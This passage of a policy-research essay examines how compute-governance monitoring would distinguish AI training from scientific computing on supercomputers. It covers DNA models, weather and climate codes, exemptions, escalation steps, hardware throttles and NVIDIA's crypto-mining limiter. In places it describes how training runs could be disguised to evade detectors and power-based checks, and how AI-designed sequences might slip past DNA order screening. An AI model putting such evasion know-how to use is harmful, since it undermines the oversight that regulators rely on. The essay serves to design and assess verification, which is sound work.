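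Training data is harder to fake. A file of DNA consists almost entirely of four letters, so an inspector could recognise it from a small sample. But getting access would be difficult, because the data can be valuable. EDEN's dataset contains more than 10 billion genes that were new to science, and it accounts for much of the model's value. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from a security think tank that follows AI in biology, also describes a shift towards private datasets of this kind in drug discovery. The inspector would also need evidence that the files shown were the ones the chips had read.

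Testing the model avoids some of these problems. To make Evo 2 harder to misuse, Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. They then tested the model on such sequences and found that it predicted them badly. A verifier could use the same method with ordinary English. A network trained only on DNA will predict English about as well as a guess, while a disguised language model will do far better. The test takes minutes and could run on a mid-training checkpoint. But it requires access to the weights, which telemetry was supposed to make unnecessary, and proof that the checkpoint came from the monitored run. Shavit's scheme of saved weight snapshots is designed to provide that proof.

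Some models would legitimately fail the English test. Carbon-X, released in October 2026, answers questions about DNA in plain language. Its developers started from Qwen3-14B, a general language model, according to AiSeek's *Hugging Face releases 14 billion-parameter Carbon-X* (2026). The model's page, Hugging Face's *Carbon-X*, is tagged for both conversation and genomics. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, which NTI describes as the company's first frontier model for a specific domain, is built for biology and drug discovery. Neither model fits a rule that sorts models into scientific and general ones.

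### Should a rule cover narrow models?

People who would exempt narrow scientific models argue from the purpose of compute thresholds. Legislators use compute as a rough measure of general capability because language models trained with more of it tend to be better at many things, some of them dangerous. That relationship does not hold for a model trained only on DNA. Training Evo 2 took more computation than training the 400-billion-weight language model Trinity Large, yet Evo 2 cannot write a sentence or a computer program. A weather model is even further from the dangers that such rules address.

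Scale doesn't guarantee ability even within biology. NTI reports that biological foundation models still generalise poorly, especially when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. It cites a 2025 comparison in which general DNA models did worse than specialised tools at predicting gene expression, though further training might close the gap.

The case for exemption is weakest where it calls these models "narrow". Brixi and colleagues describe Evo 2 as a generalist. Munsamy and colleagues used the EDEN models to design enzymes that insert genes, peptides that kill bacteria and synthetic communities of microbes. These models are narrow compared with a chatbot but very broad compared with a program that only predicts the shape of a protein. Whoever writes a rule exempting narrow models has to specify which comparison applies.

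The opposing view is that biological models need lower limits than other AI because a single skill is enough to make one dangerous. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people could use biological design tools to create pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous sequence just enough to pass the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. NTI raises a similar concern about a bill before the US Senate that would make these checks compulsory, because they rely on similarity to known threats and AI can design sequences that don't resemble any of them.

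Recent results support the premise that these models can design working molecules. Of the 33 antibacterial peptides that Munsamy and colleagues designed with EDEN and tested in the laboratory, 32 were active. These models also have less developed safeguards than chatbots. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, biological models other than frontier language models rarely filter requests while in use, even when they have some safeguards. About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database have open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

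Although biological models can pose a real risk, training compute isn't necessarily a good way to find the risky ones. Epoch AI estimates that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, though the specialised models may be better at a given task. GPN-Star, which identifies harmful variants in the human genome, is a more extreme case. 张 reports that it can train on a few processors in days or even hours because its developers feed it genomes already aligned across species.

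A model's training data may matter more than how long it trained. A limit of 10^23 operations would cover Evo 2, whose developers removed the viruses most relevant to human disease from its training data, but would miss a small model trained only on those viruses. Brixi and colleagues caution that further training on a specific task could undo the effect of removing data, and such training usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. For biological risk, then, a rule based on data would fit better than one based on size, but telemetry can't be used to enforce it.

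### What existing rules do

The former US order set a separate, lower threshold for biology of 10^23 operations, which all the biological models in the table except Evo 1 would have exceeded. Developers of models above the threshold only had to report their plans, security measures and safety test results, and could continue training.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required only "companies" to report models, whereas its duty to report large clusters also applied to individuals and other organisations. A nonprofit such as the Arc Institute could therefore have argued that it did not have to report its models. The lower threshold covered models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", a test that would have been hard to apply to Carbon-X, whose base model learned mainly from text. If the count included that earlier training, the data would not have been primarily biological, and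 the threshold would have been 10^26.

In the EU, by contrast, a model that meets the conditions on compute and type of output can still fall outside the general-purpose category if it lacks significant generality, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary published by Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a task that probably puts a model out of scope. It also criticises the classification for remaining vague.

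Evo 2 probably falls outside the rules, although they contain no exception for biological models. It is a less obvious case than a weather model because its output is a string of letters, which could be called text. But the Commission chose language, images and video because they allow a model to perform many different tasks, and a DNA sequence does not do that in the same way. Conversely, the Commission may treat a smaller model as general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

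If a scientific model counts as general-purpose and passes 10^25 operations, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. To avoid the extra duties, the provider may argue that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. For models like Carbon-X, the guidelines treat whoever modifies an existing general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most teams that adapt a language model to science will stay well below that.

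The next table applies the rules to three hypothetical models, each trained by a company using 2.25 × 10^24 operations, the same number as Evo 2. The treaty row covers only the treaty's compute limits.

| Rule | DNA model | Weather model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered as general-purpose |
| Former US order | Must report | Not covered | Not covered |
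| California and New York | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Banned | Banned | Banned |

If the DNA and language models shared a design, their power use and network traffic would be almost the same, yet the EU's rules and the former US order treat them in opposite ways. A verifier could apply the treaty's limits with a training detector and an estimate of compute, but to apply the EU's rules or the US order, it would also have to find out what data the model was trained on.

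## Exemptions, allowlists and what follows a flag

A regulator can protect scientists from false alarms by exempting some of their work in advance or by requiring further checks before a flag leads to a restriction. Exemptions save more time but are easier to abuse.

### Provisions for science in laws and proposals

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions, both in Article 2. The first covers AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both exemptions depend on what the model is for. They matter to scientists who train models, but a conventional simulation doesn't need them because it is not an AI model.

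Scher and colleagues' treaty permits and encourages AI research for specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, but it does not exempt the computers used for that research. Its examples of chip clusters that must be in monitored facilities include "every supercomputer". If inspectors can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off. A climate centre could therefore do only permitted work and still have to shut down its supercomputer because inspectors couldn't verify that work.

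The treaty's technical body may also make exceptions for activities that its director-general considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exception could allow a supervised training run above 10^24 operations, or make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A large weather model might qualify, but the United States and China could each veto the decision.

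*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to check non-AI work on AI chips instead of exempting it. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network and have it verified as AI. For a climate centre, either choice would mean rewriting or replacing a large program. To avoid changing the program, the verifier could instead classify it from its code or data traffic, develop a test for that type of program, or examine it openly if it isn't sensitive.

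### Five kinds of exemption

An allowlist names the things that a monitor accepts without further checks. These can be institutions, machines, projects, program files or kinds of result:

| What is exempt | Who decides | Cost to a small group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Legislature or regulator | None if its institution is listed, but no protection otherwise | Scientific institutions also train AI models |
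| Machine | Regulator, after inspecting the hardware | Moving its code to an approved machine | Most machines that suit modern science can also train AI |
| Project | The committee that allocates computing time | Little beyond the proposal it already writes | The work can change after approval |
| Program file | Computing centre or software maker | A new approval after every change to the code | An approved general-purpose program can run any script |
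| Kind of result, such as a weather forecast | Inspector, after seeing the output | Storing and explaining its results | The decision comes after the run |

An exemption for national laboratories would cover AuroraGPT, a language-model project, but not a university group that rents GPUs from a cloud company.

Exempting machines makes sense only if their hardware is poor at training. Even LineShine, which has no GPUs, matches about 11,000 H100s in 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let its technical body restrict the number formats chips can use, to separate AI from other work. A GPU limited to FP64 would be nearly useless for training. But on a B300, which is very slow at native FP64, the same restriction would also prevent scientists from emulating FP64 with shorter numbers. The technical body could also limit the bandwidth between chips so that they could run AI models but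 not train them. This would slow any simulation that exchanges a lot of data between chips, such as a spectral code.

A centre can approve a program file by computing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer signs the approved version, and the machine checks the signature and the hash before the program starts. This suits a standard release that many groups use unchanged, but not researchers who edit and recompile their own code several times a day. It also fails for Python, because the interpreter has the same hash whether its script analyses telescope images or trains a language model. The allowlist would also have to include every script and library, and the verifier would have to trust the computer that reports the hashes.

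Approving projects is probably the most practical choice for a supercomputing centre, because a committee has already read a description of the work. But 15 of the 75 INCITE projects combine simulation with machine learning, so a project's approval doesn't show what each of its jobs is doing. The centre could keep monitoring approved projects and use the approval only to decide how to respond to a flag. It would ask an approved project about a flagged job in circumstances where it might pause an unknown user's job.

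### From a flag to a restriction

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. A verifier can ask for clarification, investigate one facility or activity more closely, use more intrusive methods and, in extreme cases, demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. A computing centre could apply the same principle in six steps:

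1. Log the flag. The centre saves the measurements, the detector's score and the hashes of the program and its input files. The job keeps running.
2. Compare the flag with the scheduler record and the approved proposal. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, records the user, the project, the number of chips and usually the command. Staff can close the case if these match the proposal and similar jobs from the same project have already passed a full check.
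3. Ask the user. The question should say which measurement caused the flag and ask for the program, the input and the purpose of the run.
4. Inspect the code and outputs. The inspector needs to know the scientific field and must keep the material confidential.
5. Rerun a sampled segment of the job and compare the results.
6. Restrict the job if the doubts remain. The centre should pause it at a checkpoint where possible, so that the user loses little finished work, and should offer an appeal.

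Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification system that can also enforce a rule. They suggest, for example, requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. At a computing centre, the person who runs the detector could not then stop a job alone.

Most flags should be resolved in the early steps. Suppose a centre gets 350 false flags a month, as in the earlier estimate for Perlmutter's larger jobs. If staff need ten minutes to compare each flag with the records, they spend 58 hours a month doing so. If the comparison settles 80% of cases, they have to question 70 users. If 90% of the answers are satisfactory, seven jobs need a code inspection. The percentages are invented, and a centre would have to measure its own.

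Many jobs will finish before anyone answers a question about them, so the log has to contain enough information for a later investigation. If the job belongs to a chain, the centre can still hold back the next job.

### Checks on declared scientific work

A user's statement that a job is science should count for little unless the verifier can check it. One useful check is whether the output obeys the physical laws that the program is supposed to simulate. In a molecular simulation of an isolated system, for example, the total energy

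E = Σ ½ m_i v_i² + U(x)

should stay nearly constant. The sum is the kinetic energy of atoms with masses m_i and speeds v_i, and U is the potential energy, which depends on their positions x. Each part changes all the time, but any increase in one should match a decrease in the other. The verifier can calculate both from the saved files. Many real simulations add or remove heat to hold the temperature steady, so their energy is not constant. The verifier then has to use another quantity, such as the number of atoms or, in a climate model, the mass of dry air.

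Rerunning part of the job gives stronger evidence. The verifier chooses a saved checkpoint at random, runs the declared program from there to the next checkpoint and compares the two states. If a tenth of the segments between checkpoints did not come from the declared simulation, 22 randomly chosen reruns would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If half did not, four reruns would have a 94% chance.

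The two states may differ slightly even when the user is honest. Baker and colleagues, discussing neural networks, explain that the result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then 1.01. Parallel programs often add numbers in a different order each time, and in weather or molecular simulations such small differences grow quickly. The verifier should therefore compare short segments, or averages that are less sensitive to rounding. Some programs can also fix the order of their sums, though this makes them slower.

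Rerunning a large simulation requires a large machine. At the speed Klocke and colleagues measured for ICON on 2,048 chips, one simulated day would take 44 minutes, or about 1,500 chip-hours. That is only 0.1% of the computing time for the planned 13-month simulation. But a verifier is unlikely to own 2,048 suitable chips, so the rerun would probably have to run on the centre's machine under supervision.

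The measurements should also agree with the declared code. The verifier can compare the rerun's time, power use, traffic and chip counters with the log of the original job. Both runs must use the same input and number of chips, because either can change a program's power pattern.

A genuine scientific result does not prove that nothing else ran on the same chips, and power readings only weakly limit what else could have run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of A100s to calculate how much undeclared computing a power reading could fail to rule out. The worst case was 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. Rerunning the declared work, together with other restrictions, reduced this to 5.9%. When Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on training runs disguised as other work, it was 43 to 87% accurate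 on the hardest unfamiliar kinds. Telemetry alone is therefore not enough to confirm that a job is science.

### How certain a verifier should be

The right level of certainty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a job breaks the rule, C_false the cost of acting against an innocent job, and C_miss the cost of leaving a violation alone. If the verifier acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_false. If the verifier does nothing, it is p × C_miss. Acting is worthwhile when the second figure is larger, which means when

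p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a missed violation costs $2 million. Questioning an innocent user costs $200 in staff and research time, so it is worthwhile if p, the probability that the flagged job is a violation, is above 0.01%. Pausing an innocent user's job for a week costs $200,000, so p must be above 9%. Cancelling an innocent user's project costs $2 million, so p must be above 50%.

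The formula assumes that the action prevents the whole loss, but a question often won't. If questions exposed only one in ten real violations, the expected benefit would be $200,000 instead of $2 million, and the threshold for asking would rise to 0.1%, which is still very low.

Some detectors supply a value that looks like p but needs correcting for how common training is at the centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a calibrated probability of training, so users can adjust the cut-off without refitting the classifier. But the calibration reflects their collection, in which about 62% of runs were training. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the odds before any measurements were 1.6 to 1, so the measurements raised the odds by a factor of about 5.6. At a centre where 1% of jobs are training, the same measurements give a probability of about 5%. In the example, this would justify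 a question but not a pause. The probability of a violation would be lower still, because not all training breaks the rule.

People disagree most about C_miss, the cost of a missed violation. Scher and colleagues believe that artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they would put this cost far above $2 million. At $2 billion, the threshold for a week's pause falls to 0.01%, and pausing every flagged job seems justified under the formula, even when 99.7% of the flags are wrong.

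The verifier can ask about a flagged job first and pause it a day later if the answer is unsatisfactory. Waiting then risks only the harm that one more day of training could do, and a 60-day training run completes less than 2% of its work in a day. Asking first can therefore be better than pausing immediately, even if a completed violation would be catastrophic, unless the run is nearly finished.

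### Hardware that acts without asking

Some proposals would build the restriction into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses mechanisms intended to make training above a compute threshold physically or cryptographically infeasible. One of them, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, still needs considerable research, according to the paper.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes four controls that restrict a GPU's on-chip memory, which slows the chip without stopping it. Three of them change the size, delay or bandwidth of the L2 cache, which holds recently used data for the whole chip. The fourth limits access to the smaller memory inside each processing block. In simulations of an A100, the controls reduced the speed of language-model inference by up to 80%. They took full effect within 80,000 clock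 cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Ma and Forzani leave the decision about when to slow a chip to a separate detector. Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining such hardware with a workload classifier to enforce rules automatically. The classifier's false alarms would then slow scientific jobs before anyone had looked at them.

To see whether the controls would affect other work, Ma and Forzani applied them to six programs from NVIDIA's collection of code samples, which included scientific computing and graphics. These programs lost much less speed than the language model, except for FDTD3d, which updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours, as many wave simulations do. It slowed substantially when the fourth control restricted the memory inside the processing blocks. The simpler method of switching off whole processing cores slowed nearly every program.

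These results are encouraging but cover only small sample programs at their default settings. The controls also slow any program that depends on the restricted memory, whatever its purpose, so a materials code that multiplies large matrices would probably slow down about as much as a language model.

A local slowdown can also spread through a large simulation, because the other chips have to wait for the slowest one. Suppose a simulation runs on 1,000 chips, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm that slows it down. The chance that at least one chip slows down is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If that chip loses 80% of its speed, the whole job may run at a fifth of its normal pace. If a flag only triggered a question instead of a slowdown, the same false alarm would produce one mistaken message.

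### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

GPU owners have already encountered automatic limits. In early 2021, gamers had trouble buying graphics cards because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earn coins by repeating a hash calculation as fast as possible. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the driver software for NVIDIA's new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. He acknowledged that people also used NVIDIA's GPUs for weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning. NVIDIA later extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR), according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

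The available tests showed no harm to other work. Puget Systems, a company that builds workstations, compared two RTX 3070 cards in October 2021 that differed only in the limiter. The card with the limiter was no slower in video editing, rendering or photogrammetry (building 3D models from photographs), and was slightly faster. But the company tested only one card of each type and no scientific simulations.

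Evidence from simulations comes mainly from forum posts by volunteers for Folding@home, a project that runs molecular dynamics on home computers. In *Nvidia to limit the hashrate of RTX 3000 series GPUs. FAH?*, a volunteer pointed out that an RTX 3080 with the limiter ranked third on a list of cards by output. In another thread, *Is the LHR mode on my card getting tripped by FAH?*, a volunteer noticed that an RTX 3070 was running slowly and drawing only about 60 watts. A moderator thought a driver reset was a more likely cause than the limiter. As this exchange shows, it can be hard for a user to find out why a chip has slowed down, and it would be harder with Ma and Forzani's controls, which software can't read. A monitoring system that slows jobs should therefore notify the user.

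Guru3D reports that the limiter slowed all memory-intensive cryptocurrency mining, not only its stated target. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, an RTX 3080 Ti mining a coin with an algorithm nearly identical to the target's went from 75 to 103 million hashes a second after NVIDIA removed the limit.

NVIDIA's limiter on Ethereum mining was also not very durable. In March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver without the limiter, which it later restored (Laptop Mag, *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*). Miners also found ways around the limiter. NVIDIA dropped it in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using GPU mining. TechPowerUp (2022) judged that falling cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's change had helped gamers more than the limiter had.

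NVIDIA's experience is weak evidence of how often a training limiter would slow down science. NVIDIA had to recognise one published algorithm that repeats the same calculation, whereas AI training includes many kinds of network and shares its main operation, matrix multiplication, with other programs. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes a more general mining detector that did much worse. It measures how busy the GPU is and how much memory it uses to find secret mining, and it detected 80% of the mining samples but also flagged 20% of the legitimate GPU-heavy programs in the test. These measurements are closer to those of a training detector than NVIDIA's narrow check is.

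### The burden on scientists and the cost of a blind spot

Pausing a job by mistake can do harm even if the job is later allowed to resume. Stopping a job on 20,480 chips for a day leaves about 490,000 chip-hours unused unless the centre has other jobs ready to run. Researchers can also miss a deadline or lose their place in the queue. Small groups have no one assigned to answer regulators, so the centre should provide someone who can explain the flag and help them respond.

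A verifier could also penalise groups for inefficient code. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier estimates how many operations a machine should have performed and asks the operator to account for them. An honest operator whose programs run slowly would appear to have left some operations unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic efficiency estimates and giving operators technical help, possibly with compensation. The estimates would have to be specific to each type of program, because technical help could not make a memory-bound simulation such as ICON as efficient as AI training.

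Inspections can expose unpublished results or classified programs. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors read monitoring equipment on site, under the owner's supervision, and suggest the same for data centres. A computer that both sides have secured could analyse the sensitive files and report only whether the job complies. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting operators delete stored data after a few days if nothing looks wrong. Researchers whose contracts forbid disclosure need protections like these in order to comply, because a verifier might treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, which the paper notes is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

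It is harder to avoid treating sites differently. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at facilities sensitive for national security. They concede that countries might see this as unfair and that it could weaken support for the treaty. Under their proposal, a weapons laboratory could face lighter inspections than a university with the same chips. Countries would also be treated unequally, because American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any training run above 10^22 operations.

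Exempting whole institutions would remove most of these burdens, but it would leave a lot of computing power unmonitored. Even 1% of the 20,480 JUPITER chips used for ICON, about 205 chips, could reach the treaty's upper threshold of 10^24 operations in 57 days at their peak 16-bit speed. Four H100s in a single node would need eight years. Exempting small jobs therefore weakens the rule much less than exempting an institution, and it helps small groups in every country equally.

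The verifier would still have to add up related jobs. Baker and colleagues propose a similar exemption for people who own only small amounts of data used in AI inference. These owners could declare that their data complies, and the verifier would check the identities of a sample of them to confirm that they were small. A regulator could treat small scientific users the same way and reserve code inspections and reruns for the few projects large enough to hide a forbidden training run.
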